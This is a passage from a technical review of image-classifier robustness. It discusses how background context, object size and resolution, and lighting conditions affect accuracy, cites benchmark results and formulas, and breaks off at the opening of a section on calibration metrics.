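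Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy generally lost more. The drops ranged from 1.8 points for FocalNet-B, which scores 83.8% on ImageNet, to 11.5 for VGG-16, which scores 73.4%. Similarly, better classifiers have smaller background gaps on ImageNet-9. Of the 91 pairs of classifiers that can be formed from the 14 tested, 79 had a clear leader over all the combinations, and none of those leaders clearly fell more than 2 points behind on the hardest pairing. The closest case was ReXNet-R, which led FocalNet-B by 2.1 points overall but trailed it by 3.8 on the hardest pairing, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.4.

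### Cropping away the surroundings

Another approach is to remove the surroundings. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes that ReImageNet's annotators drew to cut out 96,051 objects, then classified each crop separately. Each crop covered a third of the original image on average. They ran two further tests, one with only the largest crop from each image and one with 38,628 expanded crops, which extend as far as possible without touching another labelled object and cover 82% of the image on average.

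| Model | Full image | Largest crop | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 69.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02, a supervised classifier, lost 33.5 points of accuracy on the tight crops, while Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, lost 15.7 and scored slightly higher on them. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33% of accuracy without scene context. That conclusion is too strong, because cropping changes at least two things besides scene context.

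Cropping an image to a single object also changes the object's size. A wall clock that covered a few dozen pixels now fills the whole input, enlarged and blurred. Volkov and colleagues point out that supervised classifiers trained on full photographs have seen few images like that. Cropping also changes the scoring. Any valid label counts as correct on a full photograph, but the barbershop, its television and its clock are scored separately as crops. Images with many small objects therefore count for much more among the crops than among the full images.

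The other columns suggest that these effects are large. With one crop per image, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points instead of 33.5. On the expanded crops, which keep most of the scene, it still lost 13.6, so missing context is unlikely to be the whole reason. A cleaner test would keep the object at its original size and blank out everything else. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes such a control, with objects on plain black, plain white and random noise. Using several backgrounds also guards against one of them being unusual for the classifier.

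### When the background is evidence

All these tests count a changed answer as a failure, even though people use the background too. Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. ReImageNet's annotators found objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise from the context alone. A classifier that ignored the background completely would be unable to identify such objects.

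Probability theory shows how much weight the background deserves. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and that within each class the animal's appearance is unrelated to the background. Then

odds of cow to camel = P(appearance | cow) / P(appearance | camel) × P / P

If 5% of cows and 95% of camels stand on sand, a sandy background multiplies the odds of "cow" by 1/19. When the animal is clearly visible, its appearance might favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are about 53 to 1, so the right answer is still "cow", with confidence slightly reduced to 98%. When the animal is a distant blur that favours "cow" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 19, so "camel" is the better answer, with 90% confidence.

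A good classifier should therefore sometimes change its answer when the background changes, but only while the 5% and 95% figures hold. If the classifier is used in a region where cows are as common on sand as camels, the probability that the blur is a cow rises to 67%. A classifier that keeps the old figures will still call it a camel with 90% confidence, and will be wrong on about two-thirds of such images. Using context therefore helps someone sorting holiday photographs, but not a survey looking for animals outside their normal range.

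That trade-off doesn't justify missing a clearly visible object because of what is behind it. ImageNet-9 and the pairing study mostly test for this kind of error. In the pairing study, the choosing half also classified the objects on plain grey. Compared with grey, a building background lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points, and even sky and clouds lowered it by 4 to 6. None of the 64 combinations reliably raised accuracy by more than 1 point. The background was almost entirely a distraction for these objects, though it might well help with blurred or tiny ones.

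### Training with swapped backgrounds

Developers can reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds by breaking the link between object and background in the training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on mixed-random images, and it scored 17.3 points higher on the mixed-random test than one trained on the original photographs. But it scored lower on the original photographs, where the background usually helps.

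Cutting out every training object by hand would take a lot of work. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, automates most of it. For Waterbirds, one person marked which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images, which took a little over four hours. A small network learned from these to find the bird in the remaining images, and a second network filled in the background where each bird had been. During classifier training, the method pastes a random bird, slightly resized, moved and rotated, onto a random background.

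The table compares it with two other approaches. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer of a network on equal numbers of examples from each group. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Unusual backgrounds in training | No unusual backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
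| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

The older methods need at least some water birds on land to learn from, and did worse than standard training when there were none. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations itself. It doesn't need background labels, since it can draw backgrounds equally from the photographs of each class. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of using the second network lowered the score by only about 2 points.

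How completely the labels cover the birds matters more. When the labels left out squares that the bird only partly covered, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, presumably because pieces of bird remained in the backgrounds. The method also can't remove a spurious cue that is part of the object, and it doesn't account for whether an object could plausibly appear where it is placed.

The main doubt is how far these gains carry over to real photographs. The Waterbirds test images are also made by pasting birds onto scenes, so a classifier trained on pasted birds has already seen images much like them. The study's other two test sets are generated images. Roder and Schweighofer report average and worst-group accuracy, but neither measures how much accuracy the classifier loses on unclear objects in their usual surroundings, where the background would have helped.

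When told to ignore the background, Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model with no training on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%. It did much worse without the instruction. The 70.6% is close to the worst-group accuracy of the standard classifier trained with some unusual backgrounds.

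## How do classifiers respond to changes of size and scale?

Classifiers make more errors as objects get smaller, especially when the background is misleading or the object is in an unusual pose. Larger networks and more training data reduce this effect. Results on "scale" are hard to compare, though, because researchers use the word for three different properties of an image.

### Three meanings of scale

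Scale can mean the share of the frame that an object fills. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) explains that this share varies because objects are at different distances from the camera and because similar-looking objects differ in physical size. Doubling the distance halves an object's height and width in the picture, so it covers a quarter of its former area.

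Scale can also mean resolution, the number of pixels that record the scene. Shrinking a photograph to 32 pixels across and enlarging it again destroys detail but leaves the object's share of the frame unchanged.

Finally, a change of size can mean the cropping and resizing that software does before classification. Many networks expect an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software cuts a region out of the photograph and resizes it to fit. A tight crop makes the object larger in the network's input without changing the original photograph.

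A single edit often changes several of these properties. Pasting a smaller copy of an object into a picture reduces both the object's share of the frame and the number of pixels that show it. Cropping an image to a single object, as in the ReImageNet tests, removes the background and also enlarges the object.

### Why convolution doesn't provide invariance

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. A filter produces a high value wherever its pattern appears, such as at a dog's eye. If the eye moves three pixels to the right, so does the high value, and the sum over all positions stays the same. A network that only filtered and summed in this way would be invariant to shifts. But an eye twice as wide no longer fits the filter, so the network has to learn from its training images what eyes look like at each size.

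Even the invariance to shifts fails in practice. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, traced this to subsampling, which saves computation by keeping, for example, only every second value. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre. Subsampling keeps the response if the eye is at an even position, but loses it if the eye moves one pixel to an odd position. In the network InceptionResNetV2, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

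Blurring the values before subsampling spreads each response over its neighbours, so that some of it always survives. In a purely linear system this is enough to keep the sum constant. Neural networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero, and these can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss give this example:

| Step | Original image | Image shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
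| Filter response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with crops like those used in training, moving the image by one pixel changed the top prediction for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When the images were shrunk to about 100 pixels and surrounded with black, the same shift changed it for 11% to 29%. Enlarging such a small image by one pixel, from 100 to 101, had a similar effect. For networks with blurring, the top prediction still changed about 15% of the time on the small images.

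Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted and resized crops teaches classifiers invariance to shifts and changes of size mainly for images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terrier photos are close-ups of the face. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the classifier's answer on images with close matches in the training set, but changed it up to 30% of the time on unusual images.

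Newer networks are more stable under small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the prediction for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50 and 2.4% with DINOv2, which was trained on far more images. DINOv2's internal features are less stable than its predictions. When Shifman and Weiss used these features to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match for 38% of images. This test is demanding because many of the 1,300 images are nearly equally similar, but the result matters to developers who use the features for other tasks.

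Some researchers build tolerance to changes in size into the network itself. The networks in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) and similar papers apply related filters at several sizes, so they process large and small versions of a pattern in the same way. They can recognise objects at sizes missing from their training images, where ordinary networks generally do very poorly.

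### Training crops and test crops

Standard training makes objects look larger than they will in the test. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out by how much. In training, software picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and takes the central 224. If σ² is the share of the photograph's area in the training crop, then for a square photograph

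size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

The smallest training crops have σ = 0.28, so an object can appear in the test at about a third of its training size. The average ratio of test size to training size is about 0.80.

If this mismatch lowers accuracy, enlarging the test images by 1/0.80, or 1.25 times, should help. That would mean crops of about 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on crops of several sizes, keeping the region of the photograph the same:

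| Test crop (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The best size tested was 288, close to the prediction. Changing only the preprocessing thus improved the same network by 1.4 points, a larger gain than many published design improvements achieve.

Small objects are only part of the reason for the low accuracy at 64 pixels. ResNet-50 averages its features over a grid of positions just before it computes the final scores. This grid is 7 by 7 at 224 pixels but only 2 by 2 at 64 pixels, and the share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. The last layer was not trained on averages with so many zeros. Retraining only the last few layers at the new size brings the averages close to those in the original training.

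Preprocessing can also distort robustness tests. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) found that retraining at the test size hardly helped on ImageNet, but choosing a better test resolution substantially raised most models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Part of the drop on those two sets may therefore come from object size rather than strange poses or backgrounds. The gains are a best case, because the researchers used the test images to pick the best of eight resolutions.

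### Pasting objects at controlled sizes

Djolonga and colleagues also built SI-Score, a three-part test set of composite images. They cut 614 objects, spanning 62 classes, out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered nature scenes. The size set shows each object upright in the centre, covering from 1% to 100% of the image in steps of one percentage point. The position set keeps the object at 20% of the image area and moves it over a grid of 441 places. The rotation set turns the object in steps of 20 degrees, at four sizes.

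They used this set to test two networks, ResNet-50 and a deeper one three times as wide, after pretraining on up to 13 million images. To separate sensitivity from overall accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy at each position or angle by roughly its best accuracy. With more pretraining images, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes. For size, the improvement was largest for objects covering 10% to 20% of the image. The larger network was more robust throughout. Since the backgrounds are all nature scenes, the test provides little evidence about how size interacts with a familiar or misleading background.

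Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested that interaction in *Corner Cases*. They cut out the box around each object in ImageNet's validation images, used software to fill the hole, and pasted the box at three sizes onto either its original background or one from a random image. The table gives accuracy with the object in the centre for an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 80.2% on unaltered images, and for the same network after further training on composites of every size and background type.

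| Object box's share of the image | Own background | Random background | Own background, after training | Random background, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 23.4% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 11.8% | 62.3% | 54.6% |

Shrinking the box from a quarter to a sixteenth of the image lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 27 points on the object's own background and by 44 on a random one. This fits the earlier argument from probability that a classifier should rely more on the background when the object provides weaker evidence, since a random background is uninformative or wrong. Position mattered less. Moving the object to a corner of its own background lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the most accurate network tested, by 3 to 10 points.

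The smallest size tested, a sixteenth of the frame, is not extreme. Objects fill about half of an ImageNet picture on average, and an object that size would shrink to a sixteenth if the camera were 2.8 times as far away. The further training shows that the weakness comes largely from a shortage of small objects in the training images, though the test composites were made in the same way as the new training ones. The smallest objects were still the hardest to classify after this training, perhaps because an object loses much of its detail when it is shrunk to fit a box 56 pixels wide.

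Models that answer questions about images show the same weakness. *CIVET* (2025) reports that shrinking objects to a quarter of their usual size in most cases lowered these models' accuracy at naming an object's properties or position.

### Losing detail without changing the object's share

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of resolution by shrinking whole images to between 16 and 128 pixels across and enlarging them again. It tested 66 versions of image–text models such as CLIP on 15 datasets. Accuracy began to fall only below 64 pixels. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, and the quality of the pretraining data seemed to matter more than the quantity. Models designed for larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, were generally less robust than versions designed for 224, probably because a 16-pixel image has to be stretched further to fit the larger input.

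Their work also exposes a flaw in relative accuracy, the fraction of its original accuracy that a classifier keeps. One model was right on 2.7% of photographs in a set of 100 aircraft types, and on 1% after the images were shrunk to 16 pixels. It had fallen to the level of random guessing, yet its relative accuracy was 37%, among the highest scores at that resolution. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply relative accuracy by a correction:

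corrected score = relative accuracy × (1 − exp(−200 E²))

Here E is the original accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For the aircraft model, E is 0.017, and the correction lowers its score from 37% to about 2%. The correction makes almost no difference for a model 50 percentage points above guessing.

### Small objects in unusual poses

A small object may also be rotated. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks using 17 detailed 3D models, including a jeep, a park bench and a forklift. Rotating the objects around one axis lowered accuracy by 29.5 points on average, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. Accuracy fell most at a quarter turn. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more did best, except for CLIP models without further training on ImageNet.

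Abbas and Deny then turned the objects around all three axes and also moved them further from the camera. Accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects at their normal size. A simple rule predicted most networks' accuracy well:

accuracy when turned and shrunk ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when shrunk

A network that correctly classifies 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones should classify about 56% correctly when both changes apply, because the two accuracies multiply. If this rule extended to more factors, a network with modest losses on each could still fail on most images that combine several.

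Accuracy may drop less in ordinary use than it does on rendered objects. On video frames of real objects filmed from all sides, the same networks scored only 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes.

People handle unusual poses much better than most networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose between two names for each object. On turned objects, people with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the multimodal language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and 70.1% for the best pure vision network. Another network had already misclassified almost half of the turned images, which biases the comparison against networks. On the rest, the best vision network scored 82% and people were still nearly perfect.

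### One number for tolerance of shrinking

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, proposed summarising a classifier's tolerance of shrinking in one number. Let A(s) be its accuracy when the image is reduced to a fraction s of its normal size. The characteristic scale is the smallest s at which the classifier keeps a set fraction τ of its normal accuracy:

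characteristic scale = min { s : A(s) / A(1) ≥ τ }

A lower value means more tolerance. Across 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven design families, the characteristic scale had a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy on normal images. The fitted line was

characteristic scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy

A classifier with 70% accuracy would therefore need images at 0.74 of their normal size, and one with 80% accuracy would need 0.61. Leaving out any single classifier kept the correlation between −0.86 and −0.91. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, explained 37% of the variation on its own but almost none beyond what accuracy explained.

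The relation could arise even if the more accurate classifiers had no special tolerance of small images. Suppose shrinking makes every image harder by the same amount, 0.3 on the probit scale used earlier for accuracy under shift. A classifier at 70% falls to 59% and keeps 84% of its accuracy, while one at 80% falls to 71% and keeps 88%. The better classifier reaches any given τ at a smaller size only because it started higher.

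Kirupakaran calls τ "predefined" but never gives its value, so it's unclear how much of its accuracy a model keeps at a characteristic scale of 0.61. Kirupakaran also doesn't say whether the test enlarged the shrunken images again, added a border or fed them in small, and each choice would measure a different kind of scale. Touvron and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at τ. Their ResNet-50 scored 77.0%, which corresponds to a characteristic scale of 0.65, or 146 pixels, on the fitted line. Judging by its accuracy at 128 and 224 pixels, it would keep about 90% of its accuracy at that size. So τ may be around 0.9 if the images were fed in small. If the test enlarged them again, τ was probably higher, since Pathak and colleagues found little loss of accuracy above 64 pixels.

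The study reports no relation between the characteristic scale and the stability of a network's internal features as images shrink (correlation −0.003). But with only 20 classifiers, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. All the classifiers were trained and tested on ImageNet. The line relating accuracy to characteristic scale can't extend far beyond them, because below about 50% accuracy it gives a characteristic scale above 1, which the definition rules out.

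Kirupakaran also misreads the results for individual classifiers by describing positive differences as greater tolerance. Each difference is the observed characteristic scale minus the predicted one, so a positive value means that a classifier needs larger images than expected and is less tolerant. By this definition, Swin-T (+0.057) is the least tolerant for its accuracy, not the most tolerant as Kirupakaran states, and MobileNetV2 (−0.055) is the most tolerant.

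## How do classifiers respond to changes of lighting?

Classifiers lose accuracy in dim or unusual light, and how much they lose depends on the camera's exposure as well as the light. Tests that only change the brightness of a finished photograph miss much of this loss. Training a network to tolerate such edits doesn't reliably improve its accuracy on photographs taken under different lamps.

### What light does to a photograph

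For a matt surface lit by one lamp, the value of a pixel in each colour channel c (red, green or blue) is roughly

value = k · L_c · R_c · cos θ + noise

Here k is the exposure, L_c is the strength of the lamp's light in that colour, and R_c is the share of it that the surface reflects. The angle θ is measured between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. (Cameras also adjust colour and contrast, so the values in a saved photograph are not exactly proportional to the light.)

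A dimmer lamp lowers L_c by the same factor in every channel, so multiplying all the pixel values by one number imitates it. A warmer lamp raises red relative to blue. Moving the lamp changes θ by a different amount for each surface. Suppose two white sides of a box meet at a right angle, with θ at 30° on the left side and 60° on the right, so their brightnesses are in the ratio 0.87 to 0.50. Moving the lamp to the mirror position swaps the two angles. This multiplies the left side's brightness by 0.58 and the right side's by 1.73, so no single multiplier can imitate the change. A robotics paper, *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026), notes that a change in the light's direction moves shading and highlights even when average brightness hardly changes. An object that blocks the lamp also casts a shadow, which adds an edge that isn't part of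 either surface.

Dim light also makes photographs noisier. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, attribute this mainly to the small number of photons reaching the sensor. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. Dividing the pixel values of a bright photograph by 100 would leave the noise at 1% of the signal, so it doesn't reproduce this effect. Cameras also compensate for dim light with a longer exposure or higher sensitivity, so a photograph of a dark scene can be bright but blurred or noisy.

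The available tests vary different parts of this:

| Test | What varies | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Computed brightness or contrast | Pixel values of a finished photograph | Very little |
| Photographs taken in low light | Intensity, colour, direction, shadow and noise together | The objects and how they are framed |
| Pictures recaptured in a studio | Lamps, exposure and noise | Effects of photographing a screen or print |
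| Rendered or relit scenes | Intensity, and in some tests direction or colour | Artificial appearance, relighting errors |

### Changing pixel values

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*, darkened photographs from Caltech-256, a collection with 257 classes, using the formula

dark value = β · (α · value)^γ

where values run from 0 to 1, α and β are random numbers slightly or moderately below 1, and γ ranges from 1.5 to 4.5. The exponent does more than dim the picture. With γ = 3 and no other change, values of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.51 and 0.06, so a twofold difference becomes eightfold. Three convolutional networks trained on the original photographs lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, and a vision transformer lost about 6.

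Even small changes in brightness can lower accuracy in a specialised task. In *Towards Successful Implementation of Automated Raveling Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to grade stone loss from asphalt surfaces on a four-level scale. When they raised or lowered the test images' pixel values by 5, on a scale of 0 to 255, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.3%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 87.7% to 81.3%. Including such changes in training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the altered images to 91.0%.

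The researchers then applied ResNet-50 to three years of images from a Georgia highway, about 647 per year. The images had no labels, but the road hadn't been repaired, so its condition couldn't have improved. Yet the share of images classified as undamaged fell in 2015 and rose again in 2016. The average pixel value had dropped from 124.0 in 2014 to 122.2 in 2015. After they retrained the network with small random changes to the average and spread of pixel values, its results were more consistent from year to year, though this doesn't establish that they were more accurate.

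Zhang and colleagues describe these differences as changes of illumination, but the images come from laser scanners, and each pixel value represents depth. The field case therefore shows that a small shift in pixel values can disrupt a classifier, not how a classifier responds to changes in daylight. Ordinary photographs vary widely in average brightness, so a network trained on them is probably less sensitive to a shift of 5 in pixel values.

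### Photographs taken in the dark

Loh and Chan's ExDark dataset contains 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of object, such as bicycles, cats and cups. They sorted the photographs into ten lighting types, including twilight, a single visible lamp and objects in shadow. Low-light photographs are rare in standard training sets. Loh and Chan counted about 255 in ImageNet's 2012 training set, or 0.02%.

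They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on different mixtures of ExDark photographs and bright ones from COCO:

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on bright photographs | Accuracy on dark photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bright only | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| Nine-tenths bright, one-tenth dark | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| Half bright, half dark | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Dark only | 46.3% | 62.6% |
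| Half and half, with twice as many in total | 63.3% | 63.7% |

The 19.6-point gap in the first row isn't purely an effect of lighting, because the two sets contain different photographs. COCO's objects are often small or partly hidden, while ExDark mostly shows them whole. But the network trained only on dark photographs did about as well on them as the bright-trained network did on bright ones, so the training data accounts for much of the gap.

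Loh and Chan conclude that bright and dark images need separate models, because a network trained on an even mixture did worse on each kind than a network trained only on that kind. The last row of the table is evidence against this, since a single network trained on all the bright and all the dark photographs did at least as well as both specialized networks.

Software can also brighten dark photographs before classification, but the benefit is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that brightening had inconsistent and sometimes harmful effects on classifiers, even when the pictures looked better to people. Results were better on CODaN, a set of day and night photographs in ten classes introduced in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021). *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the daytime photographs scored 53.3% on the night ones, and that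 four brightening methods raised this to between 56.7% and 58.4%.

### The same pictures under different lamps

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They photographed the same pictures with the ceiling lamps on and off, and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

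When pictures were shown on a screen and photographed with automatic exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the originals to 34.4% with the room lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Recapturing the pictures lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, far more than the 4.4-point difference between lamps on and off. Across four models, the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure and by up to 18.2 points at some manual settings. A screen produces its own light, so room lamps have a limited effect on how it looks.

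In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 printed pictures instead of a screen, under six lamp settings. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. The table compares it with the screen version. The last column shows results with a single manual camera setting used for every picture and lamp setting.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Print, automatic exposure | Print, one manual setting |
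|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 38.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 33.6% | 57.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 82.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% | 58.3% |

Changing only the camera setting recovered 24 of the 56 percentage points of accuracy that the models lost on average between the original pictures and the automatically exposed prints. Poor exposure therefore accounts for much of the drop. The researchers chose the manual setting using the test results, which gives it an advantage. In another experiment, they took 27 photographs of each print and kept the one on which the classifier was most confident. This selection required no labels and gave an average accuracy of 59.8%. For one ResNet-50, photographs chosen this way gave accuracies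 of 63.9% to 66.5% under three different lamp settings. Many of these photographs were too dark or too bright for a person to make out the details easily.

### Rendered and relit scenes

Researchers can vary the lighting by rendering images instead of photographing them. *PUG* (2023) includes a test set made with a video-game engine, covering 151 ImageNet classes and seven light intensities. In a separate test on rendered objects, *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* reports that a ResNet-18 using ordinary colour values lost accuracy when the test light differed from the training light. Networks were more stable when they used colour invariants, which are computed from the pixels and stay the same under certain changes of light.

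Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used software to relight 300 COCO photographs of 30 kinds of object. They tested four CLIP-type models under random lighting and under lighting chosen to cause errors:

| Model | Original light | Random relighting | Light chosen to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
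| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

Random relighting lowered accuracy by 5 to 26 points, while lighting chosen to cause errors lowered it by 14 to 51. Only the random relighting results apply to ordinary changes of lighting, and they may overstate the effect because some errors may come from faults in the relighting. GPT-4o rated the original photographs 3.65 for naturalness on a four-point scale, but the randomly relit ones only 2.2 to 2.6. Passing each photograph through the same software while keeping its original lighting would be a useful control.

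### Encoding the light instead of discarding it

The usual way to make a network tolerate lighting changes is augmentation, or training it on altered copies of each image. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns, without class labels, to give two versions of one scene similar internal representations and other scenes different ones. If the two versions differ in brightness or colour, the network learns to ignore those properties.

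Some networks' features change little when the lighting changes. In an example from *PI-Light* (2026), DINOv2's features for two images of a scene were 97% to 98% similar when only the lighting differed, and about 90% similar when the lighting stayed the same but the image was degraded. The example covers only a handful of images.

In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (June 2026), Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues tried keeping lighting information instead. They trained a ResNet-50 on views from about 102,000 positions in a virtual house, each rendered under ten kinds of light. One-eighth of the network's representation was trained to group images by lighting, and the rest to group them by scene. A comparison network was trained to group images only by scene. They then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on top for each task. The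 table gives accuracy with the standard error over three runs.

| Task | Scene only | Scene and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 20.2% ± 0.1 | 21.7% ± 0.4 |
| ExDark objects | 28.7% ± 0.4 | 28.9% ± 0.2 |
| ExDark lighting types | 50.1% ± 0.4 | 52.8% ± 0.2 |

The gain on ImageNet is small but larger than the variation between runs. Object recognition hardly improved on dark photographs, where one might expect the method to help most. The scene part of the new representation alone gave 29.9% accuracy on these photographs, so adding the lighting part lowered accuracy. None of these tasks includes images of the same object under two lights, so the results don't establish that the new network is more robust or invariant to lighting than one trained to ignore it.

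### From pixel brightness to real light

Baek, Park and colleagues tested directly whether training on computed edits also helps with recaptured photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, adding different kinds of altered image:

| Added to crops and flips in training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour edits | 51.7% | 50.4% |
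| Simple edits plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Recaptured photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Training with AugMix and DeepAugment, which apply stronger computed distortions, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's corrupted images by 5.7 points but didn't help on ImageNet-ES. Training on recaptured photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, though some of that gain may come from using the same screen and camera in training and testing. The evidence against computed distortions comes only from brief fine-tuning. A published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and more pretraining data scored 11.2 points higher on ImageNet-ES than an ordinary ResNet-50, but the extra data could explain the difference.

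Training on the kind of change that will occur in use helps with both pixel edits and real photographs, as it did for the road images, ExDark and ImageNet-ES. Models with broader pretraining also tend to keep more accuracy on both, although DINOv2-g still lost 32 points on the recaptured prints with automatic exposure.

We can't predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose at night from its loss on darkened copies of images, because noise, blur and coloured lamps are also present at night. A classifier that tolerates brightness edits may also still fail when a lamp moves. Zhu and colleagues found that when they replaced rendered lighting with simple pixel edits, their method's gains in contrastive learning were no larger than the variation between runs. They attribute this to the way real light interacts with shapes and materials.

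The recaptured pictures don't fill this gap, because a screen or print is flat. Moving a lamp can light it unevenly, but the shading on a photographed cup stays as it was in the original picture. Testing the effect of changes in shading requires photographing solid objects from a fixed position while the lamp moves around them.

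## How is calibrated confidence measured?

To see whether a classifier's confidence can be trusted, researchers usually group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). On a small test set, ECE can be high even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. It can also be zero for a useless classifier, so it is informative only alongside accuracy and a score that penalises uninformative probabilities.

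### Calibration of one answer and of all the probabilities

Let ŷ be the classifier's top answer and y the correct label. The usual definition of calibration concerns only the top answer. For every confidence c,

P(ŷ = y | confidence = c) = c

A stronger definition covers the full list of probabilities p. For every list q that the classifier can give, and every class j,

P(y = j | p = q) = qⱼ

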